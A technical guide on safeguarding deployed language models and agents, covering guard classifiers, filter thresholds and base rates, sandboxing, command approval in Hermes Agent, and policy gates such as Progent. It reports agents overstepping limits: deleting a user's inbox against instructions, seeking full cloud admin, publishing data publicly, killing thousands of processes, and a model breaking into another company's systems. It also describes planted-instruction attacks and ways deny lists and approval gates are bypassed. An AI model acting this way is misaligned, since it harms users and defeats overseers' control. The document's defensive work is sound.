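The deployer should estimate the workload before choosing to escalate requests to human reviewers. If the chat service escalates 0.2% of five million requests a year, reviewers get about 27 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is more than two hours of work every day, including weekends. Someone who mentions suicide can't wait in that queue, so the gate must immediately send a prepared reply and alert a reviewer.

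### A policy for the public chat service

The following example is in plain language rather than any product's format. The gate reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches.

```
policy: public-chat     version: 14
approved by: safety lead, service manager
if a check fails: refuse, and show the crisis line number

1. CHILD_SEXUAL    prompt or answer sexualises a minor
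                   -> refuse, suspend account, escalate
2. MASS_WEAPONS    prompt or answer helps with weapons
                   that could kill large numbers of people
                   -> refuse, escalate
3. CRISIS          conversation suggests suicide or self-harm
                   -> send crisis reply, escalate
4. FRAUD           prompt or answer helps to deceive victims
                   -> refuse
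5. CARD_NUMBER     answer contains a payment card number
                   -> redact
6. DEFAULT         nothing above matches
                   -> allow
```

The request for the parcel email would stop at rule 4. The crisis rule comes before the fraud rule so that someone who mentions suicide while asking about a scam gets the crisis reply instead of a curt refusal. The error message includes the crisis line because the gate can't detect a person in crisis while its classifier is down. The gate allows requests by default because an allowlist would make a general chat service useless. As a result, the service has no protection against kinds of harm that the rules' author didn't think of.

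As currently documented, Abliteration's gateway could not implement this policy on its own. Each project has one policy, and each policy applies one action to everything it flags, so the service could either refuse fraudsters or escalate crises. A deployer that wants both would need to write part of the gate.

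## Filters on prompts and answers

The first four rules in the chat service's policy require a guard classifier because they depend on what a message means. Software can detect a payment card number by its pattern, but no single word in the parcel email identifies it as fraud.

### What a guard classifier reads and returns

Most guard classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the model they guard. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is typical. The deployer's software sends it instructions, a list of harm categories and the conversation so far. Qwen3Guard returns a label for the latest message, such as "unsafe", and a category, such as suicide and self-harm. If the message is an answer, it also indicates whether the guarded model refused.

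*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes training the Qwen3Guard classifier on 1.19 million examples. Some were pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. Ordinary chat models seldom write harmful answers, so the team generated those with models that hadn't yet had assistant training. The team labelled the examples using a vote among other Qwen models, so the classifier may have learned any errors those models share.

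Many classifiers produce a score instead, say between 0 and 1, and the deployer picks a threshold above which the gate treats a message as harmful. Suppose the parcel email scores 0.62 and a bank's warning about parcel scams scores 0.66. A threshold of 0.6 flags both, 0.7 flags neither, and no threshold flags only the scam email. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages (higher recall) but flags more harmless ones (a higher false positive rate).

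A sensible way to set the threshold is for the deployer to decide what share of harmless messages it can accept blocking, then adjust until the classifier flags that share of ordinary traffic. The deployer then measures recall on a separate set of harmful examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) set several of its classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Publishers don't always supply settings to start from, so *PGuard* (2026) had to calibrate two of the detectors it compared.

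### Fixed harm categories

Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard come with harm categories that their developers chose. Qwen3Guard has nine, including violence, non-violent illegal acts, self-harm and copyright violation. A deployer can use such a classifier immediately, without writing definitions, and can ignore categories it doesn't care about. But according to the comparison of guard models in *TRACE* (2026), the deployer can't add categories.

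Qwen3Guard has no fraud category, so it would probably label the parcel email a non-violent illegal act, along with hacking and drug production. If the chat service wanted to refuse fraud but allow questions about hacking, its gate couldn't use this label to separate the two.

Developers also disagree about what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team found that another classifier, WildGuard, matched the labels in one public test set well but was much too strict for a second. The team therefore added a third label, "controversial", for messages whose harmfulness depends on the setting. Deployers can treat these messages as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

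The extra label also makes the Qwen Team's published scores higher than a deployer should expect. The scores are F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right. The largest Qwen3Guard averages 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, while the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen, averages 87.0. But the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher on each set, which a deployer can't do because it has to choose a mode before it knows the right answers. In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard averages about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen.

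### Classifiers that read the deployer's policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 with 20 billion or 120 billion parameters, reads a policy that the deployer has written and works through it step by step before giving a label. The chat service could therefore define fraud in a paragraph, with examples, and change the definition without retraining the model. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such a change takes hours instead of weeks.

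The model comes with no default policy (*AprielGuard*, 2025), so someone has to write one. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the nonprofit ROOST, covers how to phrase a policy and how long to make it.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on these models describes an internal test that gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if every label was right. The 120B model got 46.3% of texts right, the 20B model 43.6%, and GPT-5, a far larger model, 43.2%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy on a single rule. With ten policies, a model that got 92.6% of its labels right would score about 46%, assuming independent errors. A deployer could avoid some of the difficulty of applying several policies at once by checking its most serious rules in separate requests.

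OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be slow and use a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform it. OpenAI has a similar internal model, and uses smaller classifiers to decide what to send to it. The written reasoning from gpt-oss-safeguard can help a reviewer, but it may include claims that aren't in the policy, so the reviewer should check it against the policy.

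### Cheap filters backed by stronger ones

Anthropic has published the most detailed work on using a filter that needs little compute to choose what a stronger filter reads. That work began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), whose system did not yet do this. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

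In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%. The researchers also offered 405 invited testers up to $15,000 to beat the defence, and none got detailed answers to all ten target questions. Those testers faced an earlier version that refused far more harmless requests, so the 0.38-point increase does not apply to the system they tested.

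Cunningham and colleagues changed this design in three steps. First, they used a single classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. Then they put a small classifier in front of it, so that the stronger one checked only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers inside the guarded model as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces those numbers.

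| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious successful attacks per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then strong one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then strong classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier. The researchers could make the probe very sensitive because its flags trigger a second check rather than a refusal. For flagged exchanges, the system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

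The saving in computation is large and convincing. The ranking on attacks is less convincing, because the four rates come from 13, 2, 5 and 1 successes. The improvement in refusals is also much smaller than it first appears. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues measured it again.

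All these figures cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the guarded Claude models also refuse some requests themselves. Anthropic doesn't sell the classifiers separately. A deployer with open weights could build its own probe because, unlike customers of a hosted model, it can read the model's activations. It would need labelled examples and someone who knows how to train a probe. Putting a very small guard classifier in front of a larger one is easier.

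### Prompts, answers, or both

A filter on prompts runs before the model writes anything, so a blocked request uses no further computing time. But it can check only what the user appears to want. If a teacher asks how parcel scams work, the model might explain the warning signs or write a ready-made scam email. A filter on answers can detect which one it wrote.

An answer can be hard to interpret without its prompt. "About twice that amount" could complete a recipe or a plan for an overdose. This is the main reason to give the classifier both the prompt and the answer, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

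The answer filter matters more when the model does not refuse. If a prompt filter with 95% recall receives 100 harmful prompts, it misses about five. An ordinary model might refuse some of them, but a non-refusing model will usually answer them all, which leaves the answer filter as the last check before the user sees the text.

An answer filter that catches 95% of harmful answers overall will probably catch a smaller share of those whose prompts got past the prompt filter, because a request that confuses one classifier tends to confuse similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. A deployer without a probe could at least use classifiers from different developers for prompts and answers. However, if each filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, together they may interrupt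 nearly 1% of harmless exchanges.

If the service shows users the model's written reasoning, the answer filter must cover it too. Reasoning is long and untidy, and some classifiers handle it badly. On the Qwen Team's test set of reasoning and answers, the largest Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 84.0 in strict mode, and Llama Guard 4 scored 59.3.

### An independent comparison

Much of the published evidence comes from companies testing their own classifiers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no classifier of their own to promote, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. They used 1,400 prompts, 1,100 of them harmful, and 1,300 exchanges, 1,000 of them with harmful answers. A version of Dolphin wrote the answers, so the test is unusually close to the conditions a filter would face when used with a non-refusing model. The table shows selected results.

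| System | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b (general model) | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.19 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 0.21 |
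| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (general model) | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

The choice of classifier matters. Qwen3Guard's smallest version is only two or three points behind its largest, which makes it a plausible low-compute first filter. The mode also matters, since the 8B version's recall on prompts falls from 94.9% to 82.3% in loose mode.

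Computing costs are minor at these model sizes. Based on the study's figures, checking a million prompts with Qwen3Guard 8B would cost about $129 one at a time, or about $4 in batches.

A filter's overall score can hide a weakness in the category a deployer needs. Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of the prompts about self-harm, while Qwen3Guard 8B caught 91%.

The wording of the instruction also affects how accurately general-purpose models classify text. Waibl and colleagues gave each model a short instruction to classify the text as harmful or not. A longer instruction raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by ten points but lowered GPT-5.2's, so a deployer should test several wordings on its own examples.

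In the researchers' first run, a small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97%, and the synthetic examples had come from an altered Mistral model. After the researchers rewrote those examples with other models, its score fell to 94%. Anyone who writes test data with a non-refusing model should therefore be aware that a classifier may detect the writing style of related models as well as the harm.

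Waibl and colleagues' test is easier than real use because it leaves out borderline cases, long conversations and real traffic. Determined attackers lower the scores further. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which used 1,445 prompts designed to mislead classifiers, also ranked Qwen3Guard first and found the Llama Guard models far too permissive.

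A filter for harmful content is also poor at detecting hostile instructions in documents, which were the most likely attack on the log tool. When Waibl and colleagues asked general models whether text containing such instructions was harmful, the best model detected 69% of it. PIGuard, a detector built for injected instructions, detected 92% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless text.

### When harmful requests are rare

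A classifier with high recall and a low false positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it flags a request if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The filter would correctly flag about 95 requests a day and wrongly flag about 5,000, so about 98% of its flags would be wrong.

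- Harmful requests caught: 95% of 100 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.5% of 999,900 = about 5,000
- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 5,095 = 1.9%

The filter wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests, but just one request in 10,000 is harmful, so false alarms far outnumber the harmful requests it catches. The table shows how precision depends on the base rate (the share of requests that are harmful), with recall fixed at 95%.

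| Harmful requests | Flags that are right, false positive rate 0.5% | Flags that are right, false positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 95% |

Few deployers know their base rate before launch. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible rates. It notes that the precision a service needs depends on an intervention's downsides and the harm it prevents.

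Blocking may be worth it even when 98% of the blocks are mistakes. In the earlier fraud example, each wrongly blocked request cost 50 cents, and half of all attempts cost victims $400, an average of $200 per attempt. If the 100 harmful requests are fraud attempts like these, the filter prevents $19,000 of harm a day and loses $2,500 of business. If they are requests for rude jokes, the filter isn't worth the lost business.

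A single flag is too little evidence to suspend an account, because about 98% of the users suspended this way would be innocent. Several flags in one day are better evidence, but a crime novelist could easily trigger three in a morning.

A stronger second classifier can increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose it checks all 5,095 flagged requests, keeps the flag on 95% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 90 correct flags and 100 mistaken ones, so nearly half are correct. However, the two filters together catch only 90 of the 100 harmful requests, down from 95 with the first filter alone.

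That calculation is probably too generous, because the harmless requests that reach the second classifier are the ones the first wrongly flagged. If the second clears only 80% of them, 1,000 false flags remain and about 8% of all flags are correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, with attacks making up 2% of cases, one detector's precision fell from 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when they were all difficult.

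Human reviewers can't check all the unfiltered flags. At five minutes each, 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours a day, or 53 people working eight-hour shifts. The service needs two reviewers if the second classifier reduces the total to 190 flags, and 11 if it leaves 1,090. Reviewers who find only one real case in every 50 flags may start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

Because of the base rate, a classifier with zero wrong flags in the comparison table could still produce many in deployment. Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged none of 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval that Waibl and colleagues give runs up to 1.3%. At that rate, a million harmless requests a day would produce 13,000 wrong flags. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.05%, a deployer would need to see about 6,000 harmless messages without a wrong flag. It can get these messages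 by running the classifier on its own traffic in shadow mode. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the share that the classifier flags is close to its false positive rate.

### Streaming and long conversations

A service that streams its answers needs a filter that can classify unfinished text. Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that labels each token as it appears and raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. The Qwen Team reports an accuracy loss of about two points.

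The team also asked people to mark the sentence where each harmful answer became harmful. The first flag fell in that sentence 86% of the time. When the text included written reasoning, the streaming version detected the harm within 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, in about 67% of cases. A deployer can reduce how much harmful text users see by delaying the output by a sentence or two.

An ordinary classifier needs a lot of compute to check an answer as it is generated, because it rereads everything written so far at each check. If it checks a 640-token answer every 32 tokens, it reads 6,720 tokens in total, more than ten times the length of the answer.

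Anthropic's original answer classifier predicts at each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the text early. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a similar filter, trained on possible continuations of unfinished answers. Prediction only helps if the software then stops sending text. In testing, Sharma and colleagues found a fault that had let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, so deployers should test the stop mechanism as well as the classifier.

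To detect a crisis that builds up slowly over a long conversation, the classifier has to process the earlier messages again, which takes more computation with every turn. The chance of a false flag also grows with the length of the conversation. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.5% per message, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has about a 22% chance of at least one false flag.

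There is little evidence on how well classifiers follow a conversation over weeks, which a companion chatbot would need. A service could reasonably check every message with a small classifier and review the whole conversation less often with a stronger one. The gpt-oss-safeguard models can classify full chats, according to OpenAI (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI sometimes runs its internal version in the background, which avoids delaying the user. A check run this way may finish too late to block an answer, but the service could still use the result to offer help.

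### Other languages and images

Some classifiers work well in English but poorly in other languages. On one multilingual set of prompts, the Qwen Team measured WildGuard's F1 score at 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The team's own Qwen3Guard 8B, in strict mode, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. The team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but it scored only 75.3 in Indonesian on the same test. A deployer should therefore test each language its users write in.

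OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge questions rather than classification. The 120B model's best scores ranged from 85.3 in Spanish to 60.2 in Yoruba. A model that understands a language poorly is unlikely to apply a policy well in that language.

Filtering needs vary by country as well as by language. On Chinese prompts about politically sensitive topics, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 88.6 in strict mode and Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. An operator that has to pass China's registration tests would need a filter like Qwen3Guard. Operators elsewhere should check whether they want to filter politically sensitive topics at all.

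Images are a weak point for filters, since a picture and a caption that are harmless separately can be harmful together. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports that two classifiers trained to handle text, images, audio and video caught at least 99% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, but only 29% and 32% of those in one image-and-text set. GPT-4o-mini caught 55% of the image-and-text cases.

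gpt-oss-safeguard accepts only text. Llama Guard 4 and inclusionAI's SingGuard 8b accept images, and SingGuard also accepts a policy written by the deployer. If neither performs well on a service's own examples, the simplest safeguard is to switch off image uploads.

### Filters for a security team

A general filter can bring back the refusals that a security team wanted to avoid by choosing a non-refusing model. Qwen3Guard's category for non-violent illegal acts includes hacking, so the filter could flag much of the log tool's ordinary work. If a filter blocked 30% of the 400 weekly requests in the earlier example, the team would lose 120 requests a week, compared with eight under the ordinary model.

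Detectors that look for the style of an attack are even less suitable, because security staff routinely read and write text in that style. Waibl and colleagues found that Lakera Guard flagged 82% of harmless requests written to resemble attempts to trick a model.

General classifiers have built-in principles about what counts as harm, which *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) criticises as vague and outside the deployer's control. They may also miss dangerous requests in specialised work that look harmless to a general filter, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), which proposes sending each message to a classifier trained for that kind of threat.

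Even within security work, no single policy suits everyone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three example policies and describes the strictest as certain to block many useful defensive requests. Only one of the three allows a sample request to exclude certain traffic from a network monitor's alerts. Both an administrator and a thief may have good reason to want such a change.

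A security team could give gpt-oss-safeguard a short policy of its own:

```
FLAG    attack code aimed at a system that is not on the attached list
FLAG    help with hiding activity from this company's security staff
ALLOW   explaining, decoding or summarising attack code from our logs
ALLOW   attack code for testing a system on the attached list
```

The classifier needs a list of permitted uses as well as forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The gate also has to give the classifier the signed contract's list of systems the team may test, because the classifier has no other source for it.

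Other teams in the company need other policies. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one classifier that serves many AI agents, each with its own lists of allowed and blocked purposes. Its developers test every change before deploying it, using examples separate from those that prompted the change. Otherwise, a team could fix the requests that analysts complained about without noticing that it had broken many more.

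The security team can run its policy over a few months of past requests before enforcing it. Nearly all of those requests will be legitimate, so almost every flag will be a mistake that the team can use to improve the policy's wording. The team should also add some requests the filter should catch, such as attack code for a supplier's server that isn't on the list, because a policy that flags nothing would pass the first test.

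## Limits on tools, files, networks and credentials

A security team's filter can catch attack code in an answer before somebody copies and runs it, but an agent can run the code itself straight away. The model writes a tool call, such as a shell command or a request to send an email, and the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools, files and users) carries it out. A filter that reads only the agent's final answer will be too late if an earlier tool call has emptied a database.

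Telling an agent to be careful isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". No software enforced her instruction, and the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that deployers should treat the model as untrusted and place controls at the point where other software runs its tool calls, because the model can't affect the outside world before then. This advice is particularly suited to a non-refusing model, which would probably comply with an instruction to wipe a server.

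### Giving an agent less to misuse

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises error logs needs to read one folder, but not to write there or read the payroll. The limit works whether the agent goes wrong because of a malicious user, a planted instruction or its own bad judgement.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and a classifier caught the mismatch. Even without the classifier, the attempt would have failed if Claude's credentials had not allowed it to appoint administrators.

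Credentials should also expire quickly. A thief who steals a 15-minute token has at most 15 minutes to use it, compared with up to three months for a 90-day key. Expiry does little to stop an agent from misusing its own valid token, since it can delete a database in less than 15 minutes. To limit that damage, the deployer has to restrict what the token allows.

A short list of permitted network addresses makes it harder for data to leave. In another of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An address list would have blocked this only if it excluded the site, and coding agents often need such sites. The same address can host both a company's private code and a stranger's public page, so Anthropic's classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends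 code there.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Deployers should budget for this work. Otherwise, staff will ask for wider access every time the agent gets stuck, and someone will eventually grant it.

### Hermes Agent's controls

Hermes Agent is a harness from Nous Research that runs the company's own steerable Hermes models and models from other providers. It can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web and take requests through messaging apps. *Security*, part of Nous Research's user guide, documents the harness's controls in unusual detail.

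Before running a shell command, Hermes compares it with a list of dangerous patterns, such as deleting folders, changing system settings or dropping a database table. The approval mode determines what happens after a match.

| Mode | What happens to a flagged command |
|---|---|
| Smart (default) | A second model approves it if the risk is low, denies it if it is clearly dangerous, and asks the user if unsure |
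| Manual | Hermes always asks the user |
| Off | The command runs without a prompt |

In smart mode, a planted instruction that misleads the agent might also mislead the reviewing model, particularly if both are the same model. A deployer should check which model reviews the agent and test it separately.

A user who gets a prompt can approve the command once, for the session or permanently. If nobody answers within 300 seconds, Hermes denies the command. In scheduled jobs and other unattended sessions, Hermes by default denies flagged commands immediately, unless the operator has already permanently approved that kind of command. The list of permanent approvals needs regular review. If an operator removes an entry while a session is running, the old approval can remain in force until Hermes restarts.

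Hermes always blocks a few catastrophic commands, including ones that erase the whole filesystem or overwrite a physical disk. This blocklist is fixed and applies even when approvals are off, and no setting overrides it. Operators can add their own deny rules, which also apply when approvals are off. For example, a company could forbid any command that overwrites its shared code history.

The command check doesn't cover what a script does once it starts. When a request comes through a messaging app, Hermes prompts once for the whole script. In an interactive session on the user's own machine, a script can change files without a prompt. Similarly, the file protections apply only to the file-editing tools, while the shell runs with the user's full permissions.

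Hermes can also save a snapshot of a project before destructive operations and restore it later, according to Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine*. This feature is off by default, and restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email the agent has sent.

### Eight layers, one boundary

The user guide presents eight layers of security and says that it covers "every security boundary". Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy*, which the project uses to decide what counts as a vulnerability, is much stricter. It recognises only the operating system as a boundary against a hostile model and states that nothing inside the agent's process can contain such a model. The table compares the two documents.

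| Layer in the user guide | What it does | Status under the security policy |
|---|---|---|
| User authorisation | Limits who can talk to the agent | Required on network channels, but everyone admitted has equal powers |
| Command approval | Asks before destructive commands | Heuristic, not a boundary |
| File write safety | Keeps the file tools away from sensitive paths | Not containment |
| Container isolation | Runs commands in a container | A boundary for whatever runs inside it |
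| Credential filtering | Withholds secrets from connected tools | Reduces casual leaks, not containment |
| Context file scanning | Looks for planted instructions in project files | Not containment |
| Cross-session isolation | Keeps sessions out of each other's data | Knowing a session's ID gives no authority |
| Input sanitisation | Checks folder names before the shell uses them | Not containment |

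The stricter document is the better guide for a deployer. Under it, Nous Research doesn't treat bypassing the approval gate as a security vulnerability, so it won't issue an advisory if somebody finds a way to do it. A company that relied on the gate to contain its agent might never learn that the gate could be bypassed.

Everyone admitted to a shared Hermes agent has the same powers, so roles that a deployer sets up at login won't limit what each person can do through it. Nous Research tells operators who need different permissions for different people to run separate copies of the agent.

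### Why a list of forbidden commands can't contain an agent

The shell is a programming language, so there are unlimited ways to write a command with a given effect. A list can include the common ones but never all of them. A command can also start a program whose contents don't appear in the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script, which authorises whatever the script contains. No checker can always work out in advance what a program will do.

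The deny list still catches many mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident usually writes the command in the ordinary way because it has no reason to disguise it. Nous Research says its deny rules guard against an "honest-but-wrong agent". An attacker who has planted instructions in a web page, however, has a reason to avoid the listed forms.

Operating-system isolation avoids the problem because it doesn't interpret the command. If the container has no access to the payroll folder, the agent can't read the payroll, however it words the request. This works only if the operating system's code is sound and the container is set up correctly.

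Hermes supports two kinds of isolation. In the first, only the shell and file tools run in a container or on another machine. The code-execution tool, plugins and locally launched tool servers run outside that isolation and can access the host. In the second, the whole agent runs in a sandbox, using either Hermes's own Docker image or NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenShell applies rules to files, network traffic and processes, and supplies credentials from a separate store so that they are never stored on the sandbox's filesystem.

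Nous Research's user guide and security policy give different advice about which to choose. The guide's production checklist recommends the container for shell commands. The policy calls for wrapping the whole agent when it runs in production or in a shared deployment, or when it reads web pages, incoming email or other content the operator doesn't control. A deployer should follow the policy, since most useful agents read something an outsider wrote.

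### What a container leaves exposed

Hermes skips the dangerous-command check when it runs commands in a container. The user guide says this is because destructive commands inside a container can't harm the host, and claims that a container eliminates the need for command approval.

That claim holds only if the agent can't reach anything valuable outside the container. Suppose the operator passes the password for the customer database into the container. A command to drop a table would trigger the check on an ordinary machine, but in the container it runs without a prompt and deletes the real table, though the host is unharmed. Containment can therefore make this accident more likely. The operator's own deny rules still apply inside containers, but they have the same weakness as any other list of commands.

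In one of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running containers) during a long session and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Running Claude's shell in a container would have protected only the machine Claude was using. A model can also harm another company, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

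Hermes's published Docker settings remove most of the container's administrative powers, cap the number of processes at 256 and limit memory to 5 GB by default. None of the hardening flags Nous Research lists restricts outbound traffic. Hermes can block named websites in its web and browser tools, but the block doesn't apply to a download command typed into the shell. The operator has to restrict the network separately, with a firewall or a sandbox such as OpenShell.

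### Checking each tool call against formal rules

A deployer can use a policy gate to check each tool call, because containers and firewalls that allow a sensible email also allow a disastrous one sent through the same server. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate that compares the tool's name and arguments with rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Their example is an agent that a user asks to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The list tells it to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, also called "alice". One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. By then, the relevant rules are equivalent to these:

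```
allow  read_emails      when recent == 20
allow  send_slack_msg   when to == "alice"
```

When the agent tries to forward the inbox, Progent has no rule for sending email, so it blocks the call and returns an error explaining why. The agent then posts the summary. A gate that could only allow or block whole tools couldn't have limited the Slack message to one recipient.

Nobody could write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A planted instruction might cause that model to add a rule that permits email. Progent therefore checks each revision with a solver, a program that can prove whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones didn't. Revisions that permit new calls need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. In one set of tests, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

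Progent cut the success rate of planted instructions from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, every widening of the rules was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When people reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, but Progent also reduced successful attacks on several other models.

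These results don't show that Progent could replace refusals, because Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest. If an employee asks a non-refusing agent to email the customer list to a competitor, the drafting model may well write a rule that permits the email, since the task requires it. The deployer could block this with a fixed rule that forbids email to addresses outside the company, because Progent's fixed rules apply to every task and take priority over the drafted ones. Fixed "allow" rules need more care because they permit a call whatever the task.

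*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent covers tool calls but not text, and that its guarantees are only as good as its rules. Shell tools are especially hard to write rules for. A Slack tool has a separate field for the recipient, which a rule can check exactly, but a shell tool has one field containing an entire command, so its rules have the same problem as any other list of commands. A deployer can instead give the agent narrow tools for risky jobs, such as one that restarts a named service, and keep the shell in a sandbox where it can't do those jobs.

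### Rules about sequences and spending

Some limits depend on what the agent has already done. Amazon's gate for agents uses Cedar, which evaluates each request without regard to earlier ones. In July 2026, AWS added Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about an agent's history. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits an agent to sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock and quantity within the past hour.

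Enforcing a spending limit also requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* points out that an agent takes as many steps as it judges necessary, so nobody knows in advance what a task will cost. Even a simple cap is easy to write incorrectly. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. A rule that counts only completed transfers allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because none has completed yet, whereas a rule that counts requests blocks the third.

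Dogwood counts events only within one session, and the count restarts from zero whenever the caller supplies a new session ID. The deployer should also set a total limit with the bank or cloud provider. AWS's tools can mathematically analyse ordinary Cedar rules for mistakes, but not rules that depend on earlier events.

Hermes lets an operator set a spending limit for a connected tool server. The limit applies even when approvals are off. Hermes prompts the user before making a call that would exceed the limit, and blocks the call if nobody is there to answer.

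### When people stop reading the prompts

Human approval may be a weak safeguard for actions the rules can't settle, because people approve almost everything. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

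Anthropic sells the product that uses the classifier, and the testers may have cared less than usual because they weren't working on their own code. Even so, their catch rate of 13.6% is too low to rely on. They blocked only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the testers and the classifier together would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

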